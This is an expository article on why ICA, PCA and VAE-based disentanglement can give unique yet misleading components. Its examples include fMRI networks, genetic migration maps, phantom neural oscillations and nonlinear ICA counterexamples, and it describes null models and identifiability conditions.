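Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small volumes called voxels. ICA writes the recording at time t and voxel v as

X(t, v) = Σₗ Mₗ(t) Cₗ(v),

where each Cₗ is a map of the brain and Mₗ is its time course. Researchers usually assume that the maps are independent across voxels, because a scan has far more voxels than time points. They discard some components as artefacts and interpret others as resting-state networks, which are sets of regions whose activity rises and falls together while a person lies in the scanner without a task.

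When people perform a task in the scanner, researchers can compare a component's time course with the schedule of the experiment. This comparison can show that a component tracks something real but much less specific than the researchers hoped. Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009), in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, reanalysed scans of people looking at faces, houses, cats and five other categories of image. ICA consistently found one component that followed whether an image was on the screen, but none that followed a particular category. The researchers then joined all the periods in which people saw the same category and ran ICA on each category separately. By matching the resulting maps from one half of the data to those from the other, they could identify the category with 82% or 89% accuracy, depending on the algorithm, compared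 with 96% in the original study.

Resting-state networks have no task schedule to compare with. *Machine learning for neuroimaging with scikit-learn* compares maps of the best-known one, the default mode network, from three versions of ICA. The two more elaborate versions gave similar maps, but it is hard to conclude much from a single map. This agreement suggests that the network doesn't depend on the software. To show that its regions work together, we would need other evidence, such as tasks or injuries that affect them jointly.

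### Do the algorithms find independent maps or sparse ones?

Daubechies and colleagues saw no physical reason for brain maps to be independent. They argued that ICA works on fMRI because the maps are sparse, meaning only a small share of voxels is active. To support this, they tested Infomax and FastICA, the two algorithms most used for fMRI, in simulations and a new experiment.

In the simulations, each map was a square of 100 by 100 pixels with a rectangular active region, or box. Two maps are independent if the second box covers the same share of the first box as it does of the whole square. With boxes covering 15% and 20% of the square, Infomax and FastICA failed to separate one pair of independent maps. They succeeded after the researchers moved one box to remove the overlap, although this made the maps dependent. A more flexible algorithm, which learned the distributions of the sources,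 did better on the independent maps than on the non-overlapping ones. When the boxes covered 4% and 5% of the square, Infomax and FastICA worked at every overlap tested.

In the experiment, three people watched two flashing wedges, each covering a third of a disc. The researchers varied how much the wedges overlapped, so that in one condition the brain's responses should have been independent within the area that responds to the disc. They also showed each wedge alone to see what its map should look like. Independence made little difference to how well the algorithms recovered the maps. In most cases, recovery improved when the analysis included more of the brain, which made the active areas a smaller share of the voxels.

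Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, replied that the simulations had tested the algorithms on distributions they were not designed for. A source in ICA is the whole map, including its background. For the medium and large boxes, the map's values had two humps and a kurtosis close to 0. The version of FastICA used in the simulations relies on kurtosis, so it had little basis for distinguishing one angle from another. Infomax's standard setting assumes a distribution with a single sharp peak.

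They reran the simulations using only independent sources, with many random mixtures and four algorithms. The scores below range from 0 (perfect separation) to 1, and they counted any score under 0.1 as good.

| Active region | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA | Infomax, set for peaked sources | Infomax, set for flat sources | ICA-EBM, a flexible algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
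| Medium | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00, 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64, 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The flexible algorithm separated the sources in every case, so the model was identifiable and the failures came from the other algorithms. With uniform sources, for example, an algorithm designed to find peaked components would choose the angle with the highest kurtosis (−0.6, at 45 degrees) and return equal mixtures of the two sources. With two sources, a score near 1 means that the outputs are close to equal mixtures. Hyvärinen and Oja warned in 1999 that methods of this type give completely wrong results if they assume the wrong kind of distribution.

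Calhoun and colleagues also emphasise the last row, where the standard algorithms did very well although almost the whole map was active. This result is weaker evidence against sparsity than it seems, because ICA ignores the sign and average level of a source, so a map with a small inactive region is much like one with a small active region. Calhoun and colleagues themselves note that sparsity depends on which value counts as zero.

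They make a stronger case with another example. Daubechies and colleagues believed that the algorithms had separated Gaussian sources because the sources were sparse. In fact, each source switched between a wide and a narrow Gaussian, which gives a strongly peaked distribution with an excess kurtosis above 3. ICA can be expected to handle such a distribution.

Calhoun and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with the wedges. But including more inactive brain probably makes the distribution of a map more peaked as well as sparser, so the experiment can't easily distinguish between the two explanations. Calhoun and colleagues still seem to be right that the algorithms don't look for sparsity as such. Whether real brain maps are independent remains in doubt, and this matters more for interpretation, because the identifiability result does not apply if the maps are dependent. The algorithm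 still returns the least Gaussian projections it can find, as Hyvärinen and Oja explain, but these need not be the sources.

Researchers still use both approaches. *Identifying the role of (dis)inhibition in the vicious cycle of substance use* (2024) analysed resting-state scans with dictionary learning, which looks for sparse maps rather than independent ones. *Multidimensional Comparisons Between Constrained ICA/IVA Algorithms for Multi-Subject fMRI Data Analysis* (Gois, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared newer forms of ICA for large groups of people and reported that constraints made the results better and easier to interpret. Such constraints often come from reference maps of known networks. This helps when comparing patients, but finding a network is weaker evidence that it exists if the algorithm started from a map of it.

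### Choosing the number of components and repeating the analysis

Nobody knows how many sources a brain recording contains. Researchers usually first reduce the data to a chosen number of dimensions, keeping the directions with the most variance, and ICA then returns at most that many components. If they keep too few dimensions, sources get mixed together. For example, suppose three sources remain in two dimensions. Each component is a weighted sum of the two dimensions, and in general the weights can cancel only one source, so the other two stay mixed. Weak sources may disappear. If researchers keep too many dimensions, the algorithm may fit noise, which is partly why Hyvärinen and Oja recommend reducing the dimensions.

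*Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) gives the exact conditions under which the mixing matrix is unique when there are more sources than recordings. Even when the matrix is unique, knowing it does not give the value of each source at each moment, because there are more unknowns than equations.

The number of components often comes from an automatic criterion. The substance-use study extracted 20 components, based on such an estimate and on recommendations in the literature. Daubechies and colleagues also checked that adding dimensions did not change how clearly the components of interest stood out. This check is useful because if a network splits in two when researchers extract a few more components, its boundaries may result from the number they chose.

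Infomax and FastICA also start from random values and can reach different solutions on different runs. A common check, ICASSO, runs the algorithm many times and groups similar components into clusters. Each cluster's quality index is the average similarity within the cluster minus the average similarity to components outside it. A component that comes out the same in every run forms a tight cluster with one member per run.

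*Comparing the reliability of different ICA algorithms for fMRI analysis* (Wei, Bao and Fan, 2022) used ICASSO on scans of one patient receiving electrical nerve stimulation and one healthy man moving his foot or imagining doing so. An automatic criterion set the number of components at 12 for the patient and 8 for the healthy man. Infomax was the most consistent of the four algorithms with random starts. Its best median quality index was 0.98 for the patient and nearly 1.00 for the healthy man, and every cluster had exactly one member per run. FastICA reached 0.95 and 0.99, but some of its clusters had too many or too few members. Ten runs worked as well as a hundred. The study had only two participants, so the ranking of the algorithms may not hold in general, and the differences in the index were not statistically significant for the patient's data.

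Repeating runs can help detect when an algorithm is getting stuck, which *A review of decomposition methods for brain states estimation* still listed as one of the main problems with ICA in 2026. But it doesn't help detect a mistake that every run makes. For example, in the simulations by Calhoun and colleagues, Infomax with the wrong setting scored 0.92 on the large boxes, and its score varied by only about 0.0005 across repetitions.

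## Principal components of genes and brain activity that are unique but misleading

Principal component analysis (PCA) has no random starts, so it gives the same components on every run, apart from their signs. Yet geneticists and neuroscientists have both used principal components to infer structure that the data did not support. The components depend only on the covariances of the data, and very different processes can produce the same covariances.

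### A unique summary of the covariances

In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) define the first principal component as the unit vector along which the data vary most. Each later component is the unit vector with the most remaining variance at right angles to all earlier ones. If C is the covariance matrix, the variance along a unit vector w is wᵀCw. The principal components are the eigenvectors of C, which satisfy Cw = λw, and the eigenvalue λ is the variance along w.

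Take two of these eigenvectors, with eigenvalues λ₁ and λ₂. A direction between them, at angle θ from the first, has variance

λ₁ cos²θ + λ₂ sin²θ.

The first principal component is unique up to sign if λ₁ is larger than λ₂, because only the first eigenvector and its opposite maximize the variance. If the two eigenvalues are equal, every direction in the plane of their eigenvectors gives the same variance, so the axes can rotate freely, like the factors behind mental tests.

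When the eigenvalues differ, PCA is therefore statistically identifiable up to sign, in the terms of Nelson and colleagues, but not necessarily structurally identifiable. Suppose one voice reaches two microphones with weights (2, 1) and another with weights (1, 2), and the voices are uncorrelated with variance 1. Each recording has variance 5, and their covariance is 4. The eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 9, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1. PCA returns the sum and the difference of the recordings, and both contain both voices. A longer recording wouldn't help, because PCA requires components at right angles and the voices' weights are not. *From Signals to Trajectories* (2026), a primer on EEG and MEG, warns that PCA does not separate independent neural sources, and that the components with the most variance may not be the most relevant to a task.

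Dyer and Kording show three datasets that have the same principal components: a Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several Gaussians, and a line drawing of a dinosaur. PCA extracts all the structure only from the Gaussian cloud.

### Three villages on a road

Some principal components are predictable before anyone collects data. Suppose three villages lie in a row along a road, and people mostly marry within their own village or into a neighbouring one. A geneticist measures how common certain gene variants are in each village. Suppose also that each village has variance 1 across the variants, neighbouring villages have covariance a, and the two end villages have covariance 0. The rows of the covariance matrix are then (1, a, 0), (a, 1, a) and (0, a, 1).

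Multiplying this matrix by (1, √2, 1) gives (1 + √2a, √2 + 2a, 1 + √2a), which is the original vector multiplied by 1 + √2a. So (1, √2, 1) is an eigenvector, and we can check the other two the same way.

| Component | Pattern across the villages | Eigenvalue | Share of variance if a = 0.1 | Share of variance if a = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hump | (1, √2, 1) | 1 + √2a | 38% | 62% |
| Gradient | (1, 0, −1) | 1 | 33% | 33% |
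| Wave | (1, −√2, 1) | 1 − √2a | 29% | 5% |

The patterns are the same for every nonzero a. How much the villages intermarried affects only the eigenvalues.

Geneticists usually subtract the average across places before they run PCA, which removes any level that all the villages share and most of the hump. The gradient is then the first component for every positive a, with eigenvalue 1, followed by (1, −2, 1), with eigenvalue 1 − 4a/3. Because the sign of a component is arbitrary, people would find the gradient they expected whether they believed that settlers had arrived from the first village or the third.

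With more villages, the patterns become waves. The algebra is simplest if the villages lie evenly around a lake and the covariance c(d) between two of them depends only on the number of steps d from one to the other. Take a wave cos(kj), where j numbers the villages and k is chosen to fit a whole number of cycles around the lake. Applying the covariance matrix to it gives

Σ_d c(d) cos(k(j + d)) = [Σ_d c(d) cos(kd)] cos(kj).

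The sine terms cancel because c(d) = c(−d). The wave is therefore an eigenvector for any such c, and the bracketed term is its eigenvalue. If similarity falls gradually with distance, slow waves have the largest eigenvalues and are the first principal components.

*Interpreting principal components analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (Novembre and Stephens, 2008) collects the corresponding results for other layouts. On a long line of evenly spaced sites, the components are approximately waves. On a square grid, the first two are commonly gradients at right angles, and the next two look like a saddle and a mound. The JPEG image format uses the same fact to describe every picture with one fixed set of waves. These waves are so close to the principal components of images that there is little need to calculate components for each picture.

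*Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives a similar result for physical systems that look the same from every point of a grid. The grid determines the components, and the eigenvalues are related to the Fourier transform of the sampled configurations. A researcher studying the process in such a system should look at the eigenvalues rather than the shapes of the components.

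### Maps of ancient migrations

According to *Population Structure and Eigenanalysis* (Patterson, Price and Reich, 2006), Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues were the first to apply PCA to genetic data. They coloured maps by each component's value at each place. In Europe, the first component formed a gradient from the Near East towards the north-west, which they interpreted as the trace of early farmers who had spread in that direction. They attributed several later components to other migrations.

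Novembre and Stephens simulated populations without any such events. The populations lay on a 31 by 31 grid and exchanged migrants at a rate that was constant over time and the same everywhere. The researchers sampled a 15 by 15 grid of them. In ten independent runs, the first component was always a gradient across the map and the second was a gradient at right angles to it. The third was typically a saddle and the fourth a mound or bowl.

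The direction of the first gradient varied between runs, as expected on a square grid, where north–south and east–west gradients have equal eigenvalues in theory and chance determines which comes first. About 10 of the 45 pairs of runs still had roughly the same first two maps, although their histories were independent. Two regions can therefore have similar maps without having had similar migrations.

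Even statistically significant components can mislead. Patterson and colleagues developed a test for whether a component reflects genuine differences between populations. Novembre and Stephens applied it to 50 simulated individuals from a line of 100 populations, and 12 of a possible 49 components were significant. The test correctly detected that people from different places differed genetically. But one uniform process had produced all 12 components, so the number of components didn't indicate the number of historical events.

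These components still contained real information about geography. Novembre and Stephens also analysed 62 genetic markers from greenish warblers, birds whose populations form a ring around the Tibetan plateau. The first component tracked a bird's position along the ring, and the second tracked its distance from the middle of that range. The two components formed a horseshoe when plotted against each other. A gradual decline in genetic similarity with distance produces this kind of curve, so it would be a mistake to read the second component as evidence of a separate event that made the two ends of the range alike.

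Farmers did migrate into Europe, although the gradient was weak evidence for it. Defenders of the migration hypothesis pointed to evidence that does not depend on PCA, such as the dates of early farming sites, which become later towards the north-west. Ancient DNA has since confirmed that the farmers came from Anatolia.

The direction of the gradient adds only limited support for a migration, even though a theory of migration can predict it. Suppose we count any gradient within 22.5 degrees of the predicted line as a success. If all directions were equally likely without a migration, a quarter of gradients would succeed by chance, so a success would be at most four times as likely with a migration as without one. The shape of the continent and the choice of sampling sites also influence the direction. In later simulations, a population expanding across a map could produce a main gradient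 at right angles to its movement, because some gene variants became common by chance at the advancing edge and spread in separate sectors.

*A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis* (McVean, 2009) shows that each sample's position in a PCA plot follows from average coalescence times, which measure how long ago pairs of genomes shared an ancestor. If two histories give the same average times for every pair, their expected PCA plots are identical. These histories belong to one equivalence class, and choosing between them requires other information, such as dated remains.

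The plot also depends on which people are included. According to Lund University, the geneticist Eran Elhaik could place an unknown sample close to virtually any reference population by changing the numbers and types of reference samples. Similarly, the axis for general ability changed direction when a psychologist added two verbal tests. PCA gives a unique solution only for a given set of samples, so researchers who use it to infer ancestry should check whether their conclusion holds with a different set.

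### Phantom oscillations in brain recordings

Neuroscientists often record many neurons or sensors and plot the leading components over time. Waves or loops in the plot can be mistaken for a rhythm produced by the brain. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Maxwell Shinn showed that such waves can appear when the data contain no oscillation, and traced them to two common properties of data, smoothness and shifts.

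Smoothness over time has the same effect as smoothness across space had for the villages. If activity at one moment resembles activity a little later, and the resemblance fades as the interval grows, the components tend to look like waves. A random walk is an extreme example, because each step is independent of the last and the walk therefore has no rhythm or destination. A commenter on *the purposeful drunkard*, a 2025 blog post, points out that the walk's first component nevertheless tends to explain at least 6/π², or 61%, of the variance. For a long walk in many dimensions, the shares of successive components fall in the ratio 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The first two then explain 76%, and plotting one against the other gives a smooth curve that looks purposeful.

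Shifts can create components even when every neuron responds in the same way. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a derivation. Let all neurons follow one bell-shaped signal z(t), with neuron i responding at strength aᵢ. There is then only one component. Now suppose that neuron i is early or late by a small amount τᵢ, perhaps because the researchers recorded different neurons in different sessions. Its response is

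yᵢ(t) = aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t).

The slope z′ becomes a second component, which rises and then falls below zero, like one cycle of a wave. Larger shifts add a third component that resembles the second derivative of z. For a Gaussian bump with a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds and normally distributed shifts with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, the first component explains about 90% of the variance and the second about 9%.

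The same appendix applies this reasoning to recordings from a working-memory task. The second and third components related to the animals' decisions closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one, so they are probably artefacts of timing. Williams, in *Time-warped Principal Components Analysis of Neural Data*, found that shifts in timing between trials also add illusory dimensions, and demonstrated such problems in recordings from retinal cells.

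Shinn's argument combined proofs with simulations and brain data. The code for the paper's figures includes MRI images, a branching curve and simulated 1/f noise, in which slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. Nearly all brain recordings are smooth in time or space, so the problem is widespread. More specialised methods do not necessarily avoid it. Dyer and Kording cite evidence that jPCA, a variant designed to look for rotating activity, can find rotations that do not exist.

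Shinn also showed that ordinary cross-validation does not detect phantom oscillations and proposed checks that do. Cross-validation tests whether components found in one part of the data also explain another part. But the second part is as smooth as the first, so the same waves fit it well.

Changing the length of the recording is more informative, because phantom waves from smoothness stretch to fit the window, while a real rhythm would keep its frequency. The slowest phantom wave completes about half a cycle, so it looks like a rhythm of 0.25 cycles per second in a two-second window and 0.125 in a four-second window. A real rhythm should also be visible in at least some of the original signals before PCA.

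### Choosing what to compare the components with

A more general remedy is a null model, which generates data with the ordinary properties of the real data but without the structure that a researcher wants to claim. The researcher runs the same analysis on the real and generated data and checks whether the results differ. For the migration maps, the null model should include local exchange between neighbours but no expansion. For a neural rhythm, it should include the smoothness and the variation in timing. If the null model lacks these properties, the results can differ even when the claimed structure is absent, as when 12 components passed a test against a null model with no population structure.

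*Stratified Palliobulbar and Midbrain Circuits Control the Timing and Acoustics of Learned Vocalizations* (2026) used such a comparison to test how well the first component of activity in a brain area called RA followed the loudness of an animal's vocalisations. The study shuffled the timing of the activity 1,000 times and recalculated the component and the correlation each time. The shuffling preserved the overall firing rate and the bursts of activity, so neither alone could explain a higher correlation in the real data. But it broke up slower changes in activity, and two slowly changing signals can correlate strongly by chance. A stricter null model would keep those changes and break only their alignment with the vocalisations, for example by pairing the activity from one vocalisation with the loudness of another.

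Researchers can disagree about what a null model should preserve, as they have in studies of whether attention switches rhythmically between objects. A common test shuffles people's performance data in time and checks whether rhythms are stronger in the real data than in the shuffled data. Brookshire argued in 2022 that this test produces many false positives, because shuffling also destroys temporal structure that is not rhythmic. *Perplexity about periodicity repeats perpetually*, a reply, argues that Brookshire implemented the non-rhythmic null model incorrectly and that a correct version gives few false positives. The reply also defends shuffling as a test of whether performance has any temporal structure after a cue, but even on this view, a difference from shuffled data is not enough to establish that the structure is rhythmic.

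Another approach builds the expected pattern into the analysis. In *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) combined PCA with a model of how genetic similarity declines with distance, and tested the method on simulated populations. The correction depends on that model being roughly right.

Sometimes the components alone make the artefact unlikely. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) examines the numbers a neural network trained on nuclear physics learned for each proton count. Phantom oscillations typically have one frequency per component, with lower frequencies explaining more variance. But the first two components separated even from odd counts, among other patterns. Alternating between even and odd is the highest frequency possible on a list of whole numbers, so smoothness alone would put it in the last component.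 Physicists also have independent evidence that the distinction matters, because nuclei with an even number of protons tend to be more tightly bound.

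## Factors of variation in images and why independence does not recover them

PCA and ICA treat each observation as a weighted sum of patterns, but a photograph is not a weighted sum of its objects' positions and sizes. Moving a ball to the left changes different pixels depending on where the ball was. Researchers who want to recover such quantities therefore replace the mixing matrix with a neural network, which can represent nonlinear relationships. This added flexibility means that independence is no longer enough to identify the sources.

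### One coordinate for each factor

Researchers assume that a picture depends on a few factors of variation, such as the position, size and colour of an object. They want a network to learn from unlabelled pictures to give each factor its own coordinate, a goal they call disentanglement. Changing the object's size should then change one coordinate and leave the others alone. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, note that the field has no accepted formal definition of disentanglement, but this separation of factors is the main intuition.

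Most disentanglement methods use a variational autoencoder (VAE). For each picture, its encoder outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution for every latent coordinate. During training, the decoder rebuilds the picture from values sampled from these distributions. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty for distributions that depart from a standard normal. Disentanglement methods strengthen this penalty or add another that discourages dependence between coordinates. After training, people usually use the means as the representation.

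When independent factors are mixed linearly and at most one is Gaussian, a network that can rebuild the images from independent coordinates must have found those factors. Two constructions show why this fails when the mixing is nonlinear.

### Two independent descriptions of the same bars

Suppose each picture shows a red bar above a blue bar. Their lengths s₁ and s₂ vary independently, each uniformly between 0 and 1. A researcher measures the total length, x₁ = s₁ + s₂, and the length of the red bar, x₂ = s₁. These are linear mixtures of non-Gaussian sources, so linear ICA would recover the two lengths. But if the researcher also allows nonlinear mixtures, other pairs of independent variables fit the measurements equally well.

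One such answer keeps x₁ itself as a source and replaces x₂ with

g(x₁, x₂) = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

For a given picture, g is the proportion of pictures with the same total length, x₁, whose red bar is no longer than the one in this picture. Among pictures with any given total, g is uniform between 0 and 1, because a tenth of them have a value below 0.1, half have a value below 0.5, and so on. Its distribution is the same for every total, so g is independent of x₁. The argument works for any two continuous variables. Hyvärinen and colleagues credit it to Darmois in 1952, with a slight generalisation by Hyvärinen and Pajunen in 1999.

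For totals up to 1, the red bar is equally likely to have any length between 0 and the total, so g is the red bar's share of the total, s₁/(s₁ + s₂). The formula differs for longer totals because neither bar can be longer than 1. We can also make the total uniform by rescaling it, to (s₁ + s₂)²/2 for totals up to 1. The two new coordinates are then independent and uniform, just like the original lengths.

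| Red length | Blue length | New coordinate from the total | New coordinate from the red share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

Only the red bar's length changes between the first two rows, and only the blue bar's length changes between the last two, but both new coordinates change each time. A decoder could still draw every picture perfectly, because the new coordinates determine both lengths. Someone who inspected this network would report that the pictures vary in overall length and colour balance, which sounds as sensible as the correct description, that they vary in red length and blue length.

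The construction works equally well from any other quantity, such as the difference between the lengths. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this an "absurd case", since any observed variable could count as an independent component. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues extend the construction to more variables in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021), taking them one at a time, each conditional on those before it. A different order generally gives a different solution. They also point out that the resulting components are independent even if the true factors were not. Independent coordinates in a network are therefore not evidence that the factors in the world are independent.

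A real image has thousands of pixels but far fewer factors, so the construction does not apply directly to the pixels. *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2023) instead rotates the latent variables and then applies the construction to them.

### A rotation that depends on length

VAEs usually assume that the latent variables are standard normal, so they inherit the rotation problem of factor analysis. Because the decoder is nonlinear, the angle of rotation can also vary from point to point. With two latent variables, let r be the length of the vector z, and let R(α) be a rotation by the angle α. Choose any smooth function α(r) and define

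m(z) = R(α(r)) z.

In a two-dimensional standard normal distribution, the direction of z is uniform and independent of its length r. The map m keeps r and adds α(r) to the direction. At each length, the directions remain uniform, so m(z) has the same distribution as z. If a decoder f produces the image f(z), then the decoder f ∘ m⁻¹ produces the same image from m(z). The two models therefore generate the same distribution of images, and both have standard normal latent variables.

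For example, let α be 90 degrees times r, and suppose the original coordinates tracked size and brightness. If brightness stays at its average of 0 while size increases from 0.5 to 1 to 2, the new coordinates go from (0.35, 0.35) to (0, 1) to (−2, 0). No linear map could undo this, because (1, 0) and (2, 0) lie on one line through the origin, but the points they are sent to, (0, 1) and (−2, 0), do not.

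Non-Gaussian factors don't solve the problem either, although they made linear ICA work. Gresele and colleagues describe a map that turns each factor into a standard normal variable, rotates the result, and then restores the original distributions. Suppose an object's size is at the 50th percentile and its brightness at the 90th. A 45-degree rotation turns the corresponding normal values, 0 and 1.28, into −0.91 and 0.91, which are at the 18th and 82nd percentiles. The new coordinates are independent and have the original distributions, but each depends on both size and brightness. Linear ICA excludes this map because the map is generally nonlinear. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) traces both this kind of counterexample and Darmois's to the 1999 paper by Hyvärinen and Pajunen.

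### Twelve thousand trained networks

Although specialists in ICA knew about these problems, it was the paper by Locatello and colleagues that changed many minds about disentanglement, by combining a theorem with a large experiment. The theorem concerns two or more latent variables with independent continuous distributions. It establishes that there are infinitely many invertible maps f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, but

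∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere.

Changing any one of the original variables z therefore changes all of the new variables f(z). Suppose a method finds a representation that matches z perfectly. Exactly the same pictures could have come from f(z), and then the same representation would completely mix the true variables. Since the method uses only the pictures, it can't be right in both cases.

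Disentanglement can still succeed, but Locatello and colleagues conclude that it requires assumptions about both the model and the data, so that the model tends to learn solutions that match reality. To test whether existing methods had suitable assumptions built in, they trained more than 12,000 networks with the same architecture, using six methods, seven sets of images, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds. The images showed simple shapes, cars or toys, some with added random colours, noise or patches of Munch's *The Scream*. They used six metrics to compare the learned coordinates with the known factors.

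The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in these scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the other 41%. No method was consistently best, and a run with a good seed and a poor penalty strength often scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good penalty strength.

This would matter less if researchers could recognise the good networks, but computing the metrics requires labels, which people who need disentanglement usually don't have. Locatello and colleagues tried several measures that need no labels, including the reconstruction error, and found no consistent relationship with the scores. They also tried choosing the method and penalty on one labelled set of images and applying that choice to another set. The table shows how often this did at least as well as choosing a network at random.

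| | Same images, new seed | Different images |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different metric | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Good settings helped on the same images with the same metric, but the advantage mostly disappeared on new ones. Even when good settings transfer, they don't help identify which seeds are good.

The methods penalised dependence among the random values drawn during training, but people use the means of the distributions those values come from as the representation. With the penalty, the drawn values generally became less correlated, while the means usually became more correlated. Locatello and colleagues also found no reliable evidence that more disentangled representations let a classifier learn from fewer examples, though they caution that better disentangled networks might have shown such a benefit.

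VAEs sometimes find the true factors even if the data don't favour them. One explanation is that the encoder usually treats the uncertainty in each coordinate as independent, and that training under this restriction favours certain solutions. Syrota and colleagues cite a finding by Rolinek and colleagues that standard methods work only with this restriction, and suggest that the methods' success may be an artefact of a poor approximation. Buchholz and colleagues are more positive, noting that VAE training tends to make the image changes caused by different coordinates perpendicular, which seems to help in practice. Both views may be right, since the restriction was mainly a computational convenience but may happen to suit some kinds of images.

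### Restricting how factors affect a picture

Besides observing an extra variable that shifts the factors, such as time, researchers can make the model identifiable by restricting the mixing function. Gresele and colleagues propose that each factor should influence the observations in its own way, without being fine-tuned to the others. To make this precise, they consider how a small change in each factor changes the observations, and require these changes to be at right angles. If J is the matrix of derivatives with columns ∂f/∂sᵢ, this condition is

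|det J| = ‖∂f/∂s₁‖ × … × ‖∂f/∂sₙ‖.

This form applies when there are as many observations as factors, but the right-angle condition also makes sense for images. In the pictures of bars, lengthening the red or blue bar changes only the pixels at that bar's end. (We can blur the ends slightly to make these changes smooth.) The two changes have no pixels in common, so they are at right angles.

The alternative description in terms of total and share fails the test. Let ρ be the red share. If the total grows while ρ stays fixed, the red bar grows in proportion to ρ and the blue bar in proportion to 1 − ρ. If ρ grows while the total stays fixed, the red bar gains what the blue bar loses. The inner product of these two changes is therefore proportional to

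ρ − (1 − ρ) = 2ρ − 1,

which is zero only when the bars are equally long. The sum and difference of the lengths do pass this test, but they are not independent, since a total near its maximum of 2 forces the difference to be near 0. So we need both independence and the restriction on the mixing function to rule out these two rivals.

Buchholz and colleagues studied which restrictions are strong enough in general.

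| Permitted mixing functions | Are independent factors identifiable? |
|---|---|
| Linear | Yes, if at most one is Gaussian |
| Conformal, meaning that they preserve all angles locally | Yes, under similar conditions |
| Orthogonal, meaning that different factors cause changes at right angles | Locally yes; globally still open in their paper |
| Volume-preserving | No |
| Any smooth invertible function | No |

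The bars are an example of conformal mixing, because the changes are at right angles and equally large. Conformal functions are very limited when there are three or more factors and the same number of observations. Images allow a richer set because they have many more pixels than factors. Hyvärinen and colleagues list other restrictions under study, including piecewise linear functions and functions in which each factor affects only some of the observations.

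It is hard to know whether real factors satisfy such a restriction, because checking requires already knowing what the factors are. Suppose the artist had drawn the blue bar starting where the red one ends. Lengthening the red bar would also move the far end of the blue one, so the two changes would overlap and the orthogonality condition would rule out the true lengths. Still, a restriction on how pictures depend on factors is easier to debate than an unstated preference of the training procedure.

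### Distances without coordinates

The alternative is to claim less. Syrota and colleagues' result on shortest-path distances, introduced earlier, also covers angles, areas and volumes. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the decoder at a latent point z, a small step dz changes the picture by J dz. Syrota and colleagues define the squared length of the step by the size of this change:

‖J dz‖² = dzᵀ JᵀJ dz.

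A second model that fits equally well may use different coordinates z′, but the corresponding step dz′ produces the same change in the picture, so it has the same length. Adding up the lengths of small steps gives the length of a path. The angle between two steps is the angle between the changes they cause, and multiplying the volume of a small region of latent space by √det(JᵀJ) gives the volume it covers among the pictures. These lengths, angles and volumes are the same in both models' coordinates.

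A picture with bars of lengths 0.02 and 0.04 looks almost the same as one with lengths 0.04 and 0.02, whereas lengths of 0.2 and 0.4 are easy to tell from 0.4 and 0.2. If the coordinates are the total length and the red bar's share of it, both pairs are 0.33 apart. Measured along the shortest path through the pictures, the second pair is ten times as far apart as the first. Every perfect fit gives this ratio, including one that uses the total and the share. But the distances do not determine whether we should describe the pictures by two lengths or by a total and a share.

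Syrota and colleagues tested their result by training 30 models with different seeds and measuring the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. For every pair, they divided the standard deviation across models by the mean. Shortest-path distances varied less than straight-line distances, both for three classes of handwritten digits, with two latent dimensions, and for photographs of faces, with 64. The t-statistics were −8.64 and −22.33, where negative values mean that shortest-path distances varied less. The reported p-values were 1.00 because the null hypothesis was that shortest-path distances vary less, and the results agreed with it. With statistics this large, the test would clearly have rejected the opposite hypothesis.

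The digit models satisfied all the assumptions of the theorem. The face models were not guaranteed to satisfy the assumption that different latent points always give different pictures, so the proof does not cover the improvement there. The theorem predicts no variation between perfect fits, so the remaining variation presumably comes from imperfect training.

Shortest paths take much longer to compute than straight lines, because each one requires a separate optimisation. Straight-line distances are identifiable only if the decoder is restricted to surfaces without curvature, like a sheet of paper that can be rolled up but not stretched. Shortest-path distances also depend on how we measure differences between pictures. If we count all pixels equally, a large change in the background can outweigh a small change in a face. Syrota and colleagues reply that most data come with units of measurement,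 and that it is better to choose the measure openly. That is more convincing for physical measurements than for photographs, because there is no unit for how different two faces are.

### How researchers score recovery

Researchers commonly use three scores, each with a maximum of 1, to test recovery on synthetic data. The last column gives their values for a representation that contains the sum and difference of two independent, equally variable factors.

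| Score | Calculation | Sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation coefficient (MCC) | Match each factor to a different coordinate so that the average absolute correlation is as high as possible | 0.71 |
| R² | Predict each factor from all the coordinates by linear regression, and average the share of variance explained | 1 |
| DCI disentanglement | Train a predictor for each factor, and measure how far each coordinate's importance is concentrated on one factor | 0 |

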